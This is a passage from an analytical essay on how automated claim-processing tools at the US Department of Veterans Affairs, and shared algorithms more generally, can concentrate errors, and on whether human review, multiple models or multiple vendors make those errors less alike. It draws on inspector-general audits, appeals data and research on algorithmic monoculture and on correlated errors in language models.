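Steps 3 and 4 depend on the same search. Suppose a veteran files a claim for asthma, and the tool misses a record of treatment during service. The summary will leave the record out, and the rules engine will assess the file without it. If the engine orders an examination, the condition may still be found. A false match could do more damage, because one irrelevant record could both get the claim marked as ready and make the summary look complete.

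VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) notes that the tool's summary does not relieve raters of their duty to search the record and review relevant evidence. Yet The War Horse reports that the same audit found the tool had missed relevant information and identified false evidence, and that inaccurate decisions followed. VA says it has since improved the tool, and the inspector general signed off on its progress.

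The tool now covers more than 170 diagnostic codes. It was handling up to 50,000 claims a month by April 2026, according to KSL, and VA plans to apply it to 90% of all claims by the end of 2027. A single fault in the search could then influence far more determinations, even if a different person signs each one.

### What can the rise in evidence errors show?

*As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) compares the spread of Automated Decision Support with VA's records of appeals. Hogan published the investigation in November 2026 for The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University. According to the version KSL carried, VA counted more than 66,000 evidence-gathering errors in fiscal 2021, just before it introduced the tool, and more than 329,000 in fiscal 2026. A typical error is sending a claim for a decision without a necessary examination, which breaches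 VA's legal duty to help veterans obtain evidence.

The investigation also covered higher-level reviews, a form of appeal in which a senior reviewer re-examines the decision. These reviewers sent back about 23% of decisions for more evidence and reconsideration in fiscal 2021, and 35% in fiscal 2026.

VA's press secretary said there was no evidence that the tool was causing errors. He attributed the larger count to the number of denials that veterans take to higher-level review, which quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. Four times 66,000 is 264,000, so the extra appeals alone might explain about three quarters of the increase, though this calculation is rough because VA's comparison starts a year earlier. But more appeals do not by themselves raise the percentage that reviewers send back, and VA did not address the rise in that percentage when The Beam asked about it.

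Any of several other changes in the same years could have raised the share of returned claims, even if the tool worked perfectly. The PACT Act brought in more claims and, as Thomas told Congress, made it harder to decide when payments should start. At the same hearing, the subcommittee's senior Democrat said VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, as FedScoop reported. Veterans may have become better at choosing which decisions to challenge, or reviewers may have become stricter.

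VA's published figures don't separate automated errors from human ones, and they include errors in gathering evidence only if the veteran appeals. It would be more useful to compare similar claims processed with and without the tool. This might be possible because VA introduced the tool gradually, in different regional offices and for different conditions. If returns rose just as fast for conditions the tool had never handled, it would be hard to blame the tool for most of the increase, but the case against it would be much stronger if returns rose mainly where VA had just introduced it.

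There is already some evidence about individual claims. In a 2025 case, an appeals judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's service treatment records. VA had rejected the asthma claim without an asthma examination, and the judge sent it back. Employees at VA offices in Chicago, Puerto Rico and Louisville also told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed details. These reports make VA's flat denial hard to accept. But they don't support a lawyer's statement to The Beam that there could be "no doubt" the tool contributed to the errors, and they don't show how large any contribution was.

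VA also points to its accuracy rate. In April 2026 a senior official testified that it was close to 94% over the previous 12 months, the best result in two years but below the target of 96%. This is consistent with the appeals data because the accuracy rate comes from a sample that includes approvals, whereas appeals come from people unhappy with the result. Accuracy could therefore improve overall while the decisions that veterans challenge get worse.

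The 94% also counts each medical condition separately, so it doesn't show whether errors in the same claim occur together. If a claim involved five conditions and the errors were independent, the chance that all five decisions were right would be 73%. If the errors always occurred together, perhaps because one bad summary affected the whole file, the chance would be 94%.

### Why many raters can make the same mistake

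Raters who rely on the same kind of summary are in much the same position as the HMRC staff who all worked from one flawed list. Suppose the tool regularly overlooks one type of hospital record, affecting 1,000 claims. If raters find the missing record 20% of the time, 800 claimants will get a decision that ignores it. Hundreds of raters may have made those 800 decisions, each making only one or two, so the problem would look like an occasional oversight to any one of them.

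In the two-state scheme from the previous section, a shared model made 2,000 errors in an ordinary year and 62,000 in a bad one. Suppose officials catch half of the model's mistakes and add none of their own. The totals fall to 1,000 and 31,000, and the appeals system, which handles 10,000 cases a year, would need about three years instead of six to clear a bad year's errors. But a bad year still produces 31 times as many errors as an ordinary one, and the effective number of independent decisions among the 100,000 claims rises only from 2.8 to 5.7.

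If officials caught 95% of the mistakes, the effective number would still be only about 58, but a bad year would produce 3,100 errors, which the appeals system could clear in four months. So human review can be well worth having even if it does little to make errors independent. It helps mainly by making the cluster of errors smaller, and how much smaller depends on how many mistakes officials catch.

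The calculation assumes that officials are just as good at catching mistakes in a bad year, which is probably optimistic. Obviously absurd summaries will alert raters, but missing records won't. A rater who has to meet a daily target also has a strong reason to trust the summary and move on. The same Democrat on the House subcommittee complained that VA punishes employees for missing production targets while giving them unreliable tools.

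VA is exploring generative AI for claims. Thomas considers a human in the loop vital, but warns that the opacity of these systems could limit the ability of users and VA itself to detect errors. If the tool, as VBA described it in 2022, missed a record, an engineer could check whether the relevant term was on its search list. If a language model left the same record out of its summary, the engineer might have no list to check.

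A second official doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Suppose the summary lacks a decisive record in 10% of files. A rater with an incomplete summary makes a wrong decision 80% of the time, and a rater with a complete one does so 5% of the time, so the overall error rate is 12.5%. A second rater using the same summary would repeat the first rater's error 53% of the time. A second rater who worked from the original records, with the same overall error rate but independent mistakes, would repeat it only 12.5% of the time. A second opinion therefore catches many more errors if the reviewer starts with the records.

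These percentages are illustrative, and VA's audits and appeals data cannot supply the real ones. Measuring them would take a controlled experiment in which raters decided the same closed claims using randomly assigned materials. Some would get only the records, some would also get an accurate summary, and some would get a summary with an important item deliberately removed. The difference in error rates between the last group and the others would show how often people follow a faulty summary. To detect an increase in the error rate from 12% to 20% with reasonable reliability, the researchers would need about 330 decisions in each group.

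Sometimes the human check doesn't happen. VA OIG (2025) investigated an allegation that VA had approved rating decisions without the required reviews. Hennings (2026), in *Thousands of VA Disability Decisions Rubber-Stamped Without Review*, an article on a veterans' law firm's website, reports that one senior employee in Philadelphia authorised about 85,300 claims without those reviews from at least fiscal 2022 through 2024. That is about 19 times the national average. Over three years of 250 working days each, that is 114 claims a day, or one every four minutes. A process chart would still have shown a person approving each claim, but any error that reached this employee would not have been caught, whether software or a colleague had made it.

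### When people overrule the software

Officials can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct output. VA's rating software uses fixed rules to warn raters about possible errors, and its calculators suggest a disability rating or a start date for payments. Raters can override the warnings and suggestions if they record a reason. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimates that they did so 50,800 times between April and September 2024, and it examined a sample of 244 overrides.

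The results differed greatly by type of override. The auditors found nothing wrong with the 46 sampled overrides that concerned the calculators or extra payments for housebound veterans, and these types made up an estimated 24,100 of the total. The other 26,600 concerned warnings about unnecessary re-examinations or "pyramiding", which means compensating a veteran twice for the same symptoms. The auditors judged that 9,900 of these (37%) were unwarranted or lacked a valid justification.

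The 9,900 includes about 4,700 cases in which the rater was right to override the software but gave an inadequate reason. The other 5,200 or so overrides were wrong, roughly one in ten of all overrides. On these estimates, if VA had prevented all overrides, it would have avoided 5,200 human mistakes but left in place about 45,600 outputs that staff had good reason to change.

An agency could reasonably make the re-examination warning harder to override and still leave raters free to correct the calculators. Federal regulations restrict when VA can call a veteran back for another examination, and about 480 of the 660 overrides of this warning were unwarranted. In one case, a rater should have reduced a temporary 100% disability rating to 10% after six months, but instead overrode the warning, scheduled a re-examination and continued the full rating. This led to an overpayment of about $16,000.

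Even the good result for the calculators is uncertain. The auditors approved all 24 sampled overrides of the "evaluation builder", which calculates disability ratings. But when VBA reviewed overrides of the same tool in fiscal 2025, it found only about 64% accurate. The two reviews may have used different standards or covered different periods. If VBA's figure applied to the estimated 12,600 overrides of that calculator in the audit period, about 4,500 more would have been wrong, bringing the total to nearly twice the auditors' estimate.

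The 96 unwarranted overrides in the sample did limited financial damage. Twelve had already led to avoidable costs, totalling about $67,200, although most of the others could still affect later payments or examinations. The mistakes were not entirely independent, because the raters all lacked guidance. VBA had never published an explanation of what counts as a valid justification, and all 31 employees who discussed this with the auditors said that guidance would help. Raters had also stopped getting regular feedback on their overrides. VBA dropped the review procedure in February 2019, partly because its checks had shown that most overrides were correct.

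Those reviews could have helped find faults in the software as well as in the raters' work. If many raters override the same warning for the same reason, the rule behind it may be wrong. VA designed the override process partly to provide this kind of feedback, and its software has a screen where quality teams can examine each case. But some quality staff had no access to that screen, and one regional office had more than 15,000 overrides waiting for review.

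## Is one consistent model worse than many inconsistent officials?

Two VA raters may respond differently to the same warning, while a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. Some computer scientists and philosophers argue that this consistency, though it seems good for claimants, can do harm when all decisions of one kind depend on the same algorithm. They call this algorithmic monoculture. Their examples come mostly from hiring and lending, which differ from benefits in ways that weaken the arguments on both sides.

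### The case against a shared algorithm

People often compare algorithmic monoculture to planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do damage without any such shock. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and the second firm takes its favourite of the remaining candidates. Each firm can use its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate ranking from a single vendor. If both use the vendor, they get the same list.

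Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard way to represent imperfect rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of the people hired is then:

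| Both firms use | First hire | Second hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own evaluators | 1.43 | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| The shared algorithm | 1.47 | 1.00 | 2.47 |

When both firms use the algorithm, the first hire is better but the second is worse. If the algorithm's list wrongly put the best candidate last, both firms would pass her over, whereas an independent evaluator at the second firm would give her another chance. Each firm still does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and the combined quality of their hires falls.

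Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect, provided two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than that list's runner-up. Second, the firm that chooses last must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking.

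The proof starts with an algorithm no more accurate than the evaluators. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm would rather use its own evaluator, whose opinion is independent. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the firm would want it too, so at some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent. But if the rival then went back to its own evaluator, the rival would be a weaker competitor, and a firm with an evaluator would gain. Two firms with evaluators therefore do better than two firms with the algorithm. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate leads both firms to use it, and they are still worse off by most of that difference.

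*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that a single arbitrary decision by an employer or lender wrongs nobody, unless something else gives the applicant a claim, such as a promise to use certain criteria. Employers and lenders usually have no official criteria to apply. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is choosing badly by her own standards, but applicants have no right to make her pursue her own interests efficiently. The paper makes an exception where there is a duty of accuracy, as in criminal justice.

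Algorithms can be arbitrary in much the same way. Creel and Hellman describe a system that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans but had learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which the scanner in the ambulance stamped on its images. If a hiring algorithm had learned an equally meaningless pattern and most employers used it, the same applicant could be unable to find work anywhere. Creel and Hellman think exclusion on this scale needs a justification even if the algorithm is accurate, and that an arbitrary algorithm provides none. They suggest keeping several models of similar accuracy and choosing one at random for each decision. Two models might each find nine of the ten best applicants but miss different people, and a random choice would give both people a chance.

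*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a measure of this kind of exclusion. It divides the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. For example, if two employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their errors are unrelated, both should wrongly reject the same person 1% of the time. If the actual figure is 5%, the score is 5. The basic measure assumes that each person deals with each decision-maker exactly once.

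The researchers then used US census data and German credit records to train sets of models that made different predictions about the same people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. In some sets, all the models learned from the same records. In others, each model learned from separate records from the same source. Sharing records generally raised the score, although average error rates were nearly identical. In the census data, the repeated failures were concentrated among particular individuals more than racial groups, so a check on group averages could easily miss them.

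The results were less clear when the models shared a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. In tests on photographs of faces, models trained from scratch scored higher than those built on a shared foundation model, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. None of these tests involved decisions by a real employer or lender.

### The reply from the job market

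Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the dangers are smaller than critics suppose. (Raghavan also helped develop the two-firm model.) If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, even if all the employers share an algorithm. Even then, someone rejected by one firm may be hired by the next, which chooses from a smaller pool. Using different algorithms changes who the ten are but not how many. It can even leave out someone whom every algorithm ranks second, if each firm has a different favourite.

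Hedden and Raghavan concede that the argument depends on a fixed number of jobs. If every firm hired anyone who scored above a set threshold, more people would get jobs when firms used different algorithms than when they shared one. They reply that this assumes more jobs are available. They make a similar concession about film awards, since every jury could choose the same actor.

They also think a single algorithm might make discrimination easier to detect and remove. When many algorithms interact, the result also depends on things like the order in which firms hire, and an unfair outcome is harder to trace to its source.

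Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several independent assessments of a candidate contain more information than one, and a single shared ranking throws most of it away. But an ensemble can combine the assessments, for example by averaging them, and give every firm the result. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, the ensemble selected the best people, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse. However, the simulated assessments had independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan consider implausible in practice. They also admit that somebody would have to collect human opinions to build an ensemble from them, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

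The objection they find most compelling is that a shared algorithm limits learning. If it underrates a good candidate and nobody hires her, nobody discovers the mistake. In their simulations, firms with different starting information tried a better mix of people and learned more about who was good. An ensemble also reduced this disadvantage of a shared algorithm.

Other work on hiring suggests that firms' freedom to choose limits the damage. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that the total value of the people hired is always at least half of the best achievable, and the loss is often much smaller than half. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also bounds the loss and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of markets it studies.

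### Which arguments apply to benefits?

None of these papers models a benefit agency, so applying their results to one means inferring from their assumptions. Two differences are especially important. Anyone who meets the legal conditions for an entitlement should receive it, so one person's award doesn't displace another's. And a claimant like Ruth must deal with the one agency that runs the scheme.

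The paradox in the two-firm model largely disappears in benefits claims, because it arises from firms competing for the same people. If a shared model is more accurate than officials on each claim, using it for every claim will produce fewer errors on average. The paradox could return in schemes with a fixed number of places, such as subsidised housing with a waiting list.

But the main reply to the exclusion argument also fails, because no fixed total limits how many people an agency can wrongly refuse. In this respect, entitlements are closer to Hedden and Raghavan's example of film awards than to their example of jobs.

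A variety of officials isn't automatically better for claimants, because Ruth's own risk is no higher under an equally accurate model. Bommasani and colleagues point out that their measure is always 1 when there is only one decision-maker, so it is uninformative about a single decision by a single agency.

The measure is useful when a person depends on several decisions. Suppose 100,000 people claim two benefits, and each scheme wrongly refuses 5% of them. If the errors are unrelated, about 250 people will wrongly be refused both benefits. If one vendor's product makes the same mistakes in both schemes, 5,000 people will be, which is 20 times as many and gives a score of 20.

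Creel and Hellman's argument changes most when applied to benefits. They limit it to fields without specific criteria for decisions, whereas a benefit agency has to apply criteria set by law. A wrongful denial therefore wrongs Ruth even if it happens to nobody else, whether a model or an eccentric official made it. Their argument about scale still adds a reason to worry about a single model, but their tolerance of isolated arbitrary decisions doesn't justify inconsistent officials.

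The proposal to choose among models at random would bring chance into decisions about a legal entitlement, but chance already plays a part if the result depends on which official opens the file. Randomly assigning claims to equally accurate models would leave each claimant's risk of a wrong decision unchanged and could reduce the number of people harmed by any one fault. However, two identical claims could get different answers, which an agency would find hard to defend to the person it refused.

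Hedden and Raghavan are partly right that a single algorithm is easier to correct. Once HMRC knew what had gone wrong with its travel data, it could restore thousands of Child Benefit payments with one automated check. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and VBA dismissed an early warning about its automated letters. The argument about learning is weaker for benefits than for hiring. An employer can see how well a new recruit works, but the agency learns little about whether Ruth was entitled by paying her.

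The debate also leaves out the clustering of errors that the variance formula describes. Kleinberg and Raghavan set shocks aside to show that monoculture can cause harm without them. Hedden and Raghavan mostly discuss who gets hired and how good they are. Neither paper considers an appeals system that can handle only a limited number of cases a year.

Avoiding clusters of errors can justify some loss of accuracy. The two-state scheme averaged 5,000 errors a year, and its expected wait was 9,800 person-years. Officials who made independent errors on 14% of the 100,000 claims would cause the same amount of waiting and wrongly refuse 14,000 people a year, nearly three times as many. An agency worried mainly about long waits could reasonably prefer officials with an error rate of, say, 8%, but one worried mainly about the number of wrongful denials would choose the model.

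### How much do officials differ?

To choose between one model and many officials, an agency needs to know how often its officials err and how often they disagree. It could give the same files to many officials and compare the results. Comparing approval rates takes less work, and it is a fair test if an office assigns files at random, because each official should then see a similar mix of claims. If one official approves 50% of claims and another approves 65%, the result must depend on the official in at least 15% of claims. The true figure could be higher, because two officials with the same approval rate may approve different people.

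In their 2026 reviews of joint ratings and benefit reductions, VA's auditors compared each sampled decision with the rules. This gives an error rate, but it doesn't measure how often officials would disagree about the same claim.

Studies of hiring and credit scoring have found large differences between firms. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. Creel and Hellman cite a finding that 29% of consumers had credit scores that differed by at least 50 points between three credit bureaus. Neither figure measures how much disability examiners differ.

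Interviews at VA do show that officials can read the same rule differently. Veterans with a joint disability caused by their service should receive at least the lowest rating that pays compensation if there is credible evidence of painful motion. A court decided in 2015 that the veteran's own account can be enough. VA OIG's *Review of Assignment of Noncompensable Musculoskeletal Joint Disabilities* (2026) draws on interviews with 51 raters and quality reviewers at three offices. One employee would have given a rating that paid nothing if the painful motion appeared only in the medical history. Another would have sent the report back to the examiner. According to the auditors, both should have accepted the evidence.

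Managers at head office disagreed too. The head of the team that writes the manual said the pain had to involve movement, while the assistant director of training thought pain alone was enough but wasn't certain. In April 2026, VBA asked VA's lawyers for a definitive answer.

This kind of disagreement is unfair to veterans, but it limits how many claims one official's misreading can affect. If 200 officials share 100,000 claims equally, a mistake that only one of them makes can affect at most 500.

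### Officials share mistakes too

Officials in the same agency also share training, a manual, forms and software. GAO, Congress's audit office, has kept VA's management of disability claims on its High-Risk List since 2003, long before VA began using Automated Decision Support, and its concerns include the quality of decisions (GAO, 2025).

Even a moderate correlation between officials' errors can remove their advantage in waiting times. If officials erred independently on 10% of claims, claimants would wait a total of 5,000 person-years, about half as long as under the two-state model. With an error correlation of about 0.11, the expected wait would be the same as under the two-state model.

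VA OIG's review of joint ratings shows how such a correlation could arise. It estimates that 32,000 of 64,000 decisions to pay nothing for a joint disability were wrong, and that 12,000 of these errors led to underpayments totalling at least $45 million. One veteran received $29,130 in back pay after the auditors found that a rater had overlooked evidence of a painful knee.

VBA's manual uses "painful joint" in one paragraph and "painful motion" a few paragraphs later. Raters must also use the evaluation builder. Its options for painful motion differ between the knee and the shoulder and don't show whether the veteran's own account counts. In March 2025, quality staff warned that leaving the painful-motion boxes unticked could prevent the correct rating from appearing. Raters were still confused when the auditors visited that summer.

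However, 31 of the 50 errors in the sample involved objective evidence of painful motion as well as the veteran's account, so the dispute over that account can't fully explain the errors. Some may have been ordinary oversights that varied from rater to rater, and others may have come from the boxes in the software. The auditors also sampled only ratings that paid nothing, so they could not see how many raters had handled similar evidence correctly. Without those cases, nobody can calculate how strongly the errors were correlated.

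Confusion about evidence led raters to underpay joint claims by giving the veteran's account too little weight, and to overpay claims for painful scars by giving it too much. Military Times reports that VA's auditors found errors in an estimated 17,900 of 47,300 scar decisions. The questionnaire that doctors complete did not clearly distinguish objective evidence from the veteran's account. Raters sometimes awarded benefits without the objective evidence that scar claims require, and overpaid by about $5.6 million in total.

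The errors in benefit reductions had a different kind of common cause. VA must normally give veterans written notice and 60 days to respond before it cuts their disability benefits. VA OIG estimates that staff made at least one error in 9,300 of 27,100 cases, including 4,000 in which they did not give veterans sufficient due process. VBA had no standard computer-generated letter for correcting a clear mistake in an earlier decision. Not having one could raise every employee's error rate without making their letters wrong in the same way.

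The three reviews of manual decisions produced these estimates:

| Decisions reviewed | Any error | Payment error |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ratings that paid nothing | 50% | 19% |
| Painful scars | 38% | 2% |
| Proposed reductions in benefits | 34% | 15% |

These percentages count different kinds of error, so they are not comparable measures of how well officials work. For joints, an error means that the rating was wrong, but for reductions it can also mean an incomplete letter, an outdated internal record or a missing final decision. VBA complained that only seven of the 60 errors in the scar sample had affected payments, and said this was about 0.015% of all decisions. But it divided the seven errors by all 47,300 decisions, although the auditors had checked only a sample. The auditors estimated that 920 decisions, or about 2%, involved overpayments.

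Comparisons with automated decisions are even less reliable. Nearly all of the automated death claims had a legal or procedural defect, and about 5% had a payment error. The defect rate was about three times that of the manual reductions, and the payment error rate was about a third of theirs. Neither comparison is fair, because the software granted only claims that met all of its rules, while the reductions involved disputed medical evidence and several rounds of correspondence.

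VA's auditors recommended a standard letter for reductions, and VBA agreed. This should prevent many of the mistakes staff make when they prepare letters individually, but any omission in the standard text would be repeated in every letter that uses it.

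## Do several models or several vendors make errors less alike?

An agency could use more than one model to try to keep one model's mistakes from spreading through the whole caseload. Splitting claims among several models limits how many claims a defect in one model can affect. Double-checking runs two models on every claim and compares the results. This can protect a claimant from a wrong decision, but only if the two models make different mistakes.

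### Splitting the caseload

Suppose the agency in the two-state scheme divides its 100,000 claims equally among four models. Each model independently has a 5% chance of a bad year, when it errs on 62% of its claims instead of 2%. The expected total is still 5,000 errors, and Ruth's risk is still 5%. The chance that at least one model has a bad year rises from 5% to 18.5%. But if only one does, the scheme makes 17,000 errors instead of 62,000, and all four would have a bad year together about once in 160,000 years. The expected wait for appeals falls from 9,800 person-years to about 3,400.

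These gains disappear if the models' errors have the same cause. HMRC's travel data would have caused errors in four models as easily as in one, and if four vendors misread a regulation the same way, their systems will all refuse the same people. Splitting the claims also leaves the agency with four systems to test and update, but protects it somewhat against an outage at one supplier if the others can take on the extra claims.

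### Checking each claim twice

Now take two models that each make the wrong decision on 5% of claims, and an agency that sends every disagreement to an official. If the question is simply whether to pay, two wrong decisions always match, so the agency misses exactly those claims on which both models err. Their share is p² + rp(1 − p), the formula for two loans that both default, except that r is now the correlation between the two models' errors on the same claim. With independent errors the share is 0.25%. With a correlation of 0.5 it is about 2.6%, or ten times as much. In 100,000 claims, the results would be:

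| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 250 | 2,625 |
| One wrong, so they disagree | 9,500 | 4,750 |
| Both right | 90,250 | 92,625 |

The correlated pair is wrong in 2.8% of the decisions on which its models agree, compared with 0.28% for the independent pair. Yet the correlated pair would look better to the agency, because its models disagree half as often, leaving officials half as much work, and a manager could easily take the 95% agreement as a sign of quality. The correlated check would still remove nearly half of the 5,000 errors that one model would have made alone, if officials settled every disagreement correctly.

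An agency with too few officials might instead refuse a claim only when both models would refuse it. Eligible claimants are then wrongly refused only if both models are wrong, which is less likely when the models' errors are independent. But ineligible claimants get paid if either model is wrong, so independence increases wrongful grants. If each model is wrong about 5% of ineligible claimants, the pair will wrongly pay 9.75% of them with independent errors and 7.4% with a correlation of 0.5.

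### How often do language models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions: Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, and one from the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

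Wrong answers matched more often when the models came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were of similar size. On Hugging Face, a shared company raised the rate of matching wrong answers by about seven percentage points, and a shared architecture by about eight. When both models were more accurate, their remaining mistakes also matched more often, even if they had different makers and designs. An agency that buys the two most accurate models may therefore get less independence than it expects. Different brand names are not reliable evidence of independence either. A Google model and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

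The agency can't use the 60% figure directly in the double-check calculation, because it describes only questions that both models got wrong. On a yes-or-no decision, two wrong answers always match. The agency needs to know how often both models are wrong about the same claim.

A test in law comes closer to benefits work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The benchmark gives no chance level for this figure, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60%. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

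Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help holds for an agency that already knows which model is best. But the 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and the vote beat 11 of them, so voting did cancel some errors. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time, so voting cancelled far fewer errors than it could have. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, the models in each ensemble did make independent errors.

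The benchmark paper also reports that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, and it presents this as knowledge that voting failed to recover. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so the figure is very weak evidence of such knowledge.

Shared errors are harder to catch if the models also appear confident. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) put 46 graduate-level science questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models, asking each question many times. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer to ten of the 15 questions they both missed (67%). GPT-4.1 matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten of 14 shared misses (71%) and Claude Opus 4.7 on six of 12 (50%). The match rates expected by chance, given which wrong options each model tended to choose, were 31%, 38%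 and 27%. The models mostly gave the same wrong answers when asked again, so repeating the questions would not have exposed the errors.

Ding calls this comparison exploratory, and the numbers are so small that the Opus result could easily be due to chance. Some questions may also have the wrong official answer, in which case models that answered correctly would appear to share an error.

Ding's main study suggests that asking the same model again, the cheapest way to double-check an answer, is a poor safeguard on hard questions. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its 50 attempts, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models would probably get more of the questions right, but repeated sampling would still mainly test whether an answer is stable.

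### Shared flaws or hard cases?

Two models can fail on the same claims simply because those claims are difficult. If each model errs on 1% of easy claims, which make up 80% of the caseload, and on 21% of hard ones, its overall error rate is 5%. Even if the models' errors are independent within each group, both will be wrong on 0.89% of all claims, more than three times the 0.25% expected from multiplying their overall error rates. An analyst who ignored difficulty would find a correlation of 0.13 between the models' errors and might attribute the correlation to their training.

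*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that earlier studies are open to this objection, including one by Kim and colleagues that Garg co-wrote. Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed the same two leaderboards using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question two values, d for how easy it is and a for how strongly ability affects the result. The chance of a right answer depends on aθ + d, and only agreement beyond what this predicts counts as excess. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

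This doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same weakness, the questions affected by it will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation seemed to vanish, but it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation.

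For Helm, Jo and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models are really independent or too similar to reveal their dependence. The Hugging Face results are clearer. The models formed two clusters that seemed to follow who had developed them, not which subjects they were good at, and they take this as evidence of some real dependence. They advise researchers to choose a baseline for theoretical reasons, test the result against other reasonable baselines and investigate any differences.

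An agency can avoid part of this dispute by counting how often both models are wrong on past claims whose correct outcome it knows. If both would wrongly refuse Ruth, the second check doesn't help her, whatever the cause of the errors. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the models share a flaw, one with different training might correct it. If the claim is hard because a hospital record is missing, a third model will probably struggle too, and the agency would do better to spend the money on getting the record.

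### What multiple-choice tests leave out

A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, but a benefit decision may depend on a fact that nobody has pointed out. On the Colombian benchmark's questions that required a written answer, no model scored above about 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only 53% of the laws and rulings that the models cited by number were correct. Other language models gave these scores, and human experts who rechecked a sample were more generous. Still, someone who looked only at the 90.5% could badly overestimate how well the best model would explain a refusal.

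The models also answered without documents or internet access. A benefits tool would have the claimant's file and probably the agency's manual, so it might make fewer mistakes about the law. But it could overlook a page in the file, an error that none of these tests measured.

The order of the options can also affect the answers. When Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, fell from 50% to 29%, though on only 48 questions. The model also tended to avoid option D, regardless of its content. If two models share a bias like this, they will agree more often on a multiple-choice test for reasons unrelated to a claimant's file.

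Kim and colleagues ran one test closer to casework, in which 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions. They measured the models' errors against their own ratings of 450 pairs of CV and job. The correlation between models' errors was about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies. That would be alarming if one model were used to check another, but part of it may come from the human ratings. If the researchers rated a CV too harshly, every model that rated it fairly would appear to make the same mistake.

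### Training several models on the same records

Some agencies might train several models of their own on past claims. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when this can prevent all the models from failing the same person. If each model learns from its own independent sample and has a 10% chance of being wrong about Ruth's claim, the chance that three models are all wrong about it is 0.1%. If the models share one sample, whether training several helps depends on why they fail.

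One possible reason is chance in training, such as the random order in which the software processes the records. Retraining with new random choices can produce a model that gets Ruth right. Cohen and colleagues call a training procedure stable if, with the same random choices, it nearly always produces the same model from different samples. They prove that if the procedure is stable enough, the chance that every model fails falls exponentially with the number of models.

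The other reason is that the sample contains nobody like Ruth. If one claimant in 1,000 has her combination of conditions, a random sample of 1,000 past claims has a 37% chance of including none of them. Ten models trained on a sample without such claimants could all be accurate overall and still all refuse her. To cut the chance of missing the group to 1%, the agency would need about 4,600 claims, and to cut it to 0.1%, about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that extra data on roughly this scale is sometimes necessary, however the agency trains its models. Their proof covers simple yes-or-no classifiers when a perfect rule exists. Language models and real benefit law are messier, but adding models can't make up for evidence missing from the data.

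### One model as drafter, checker and appeal clerk

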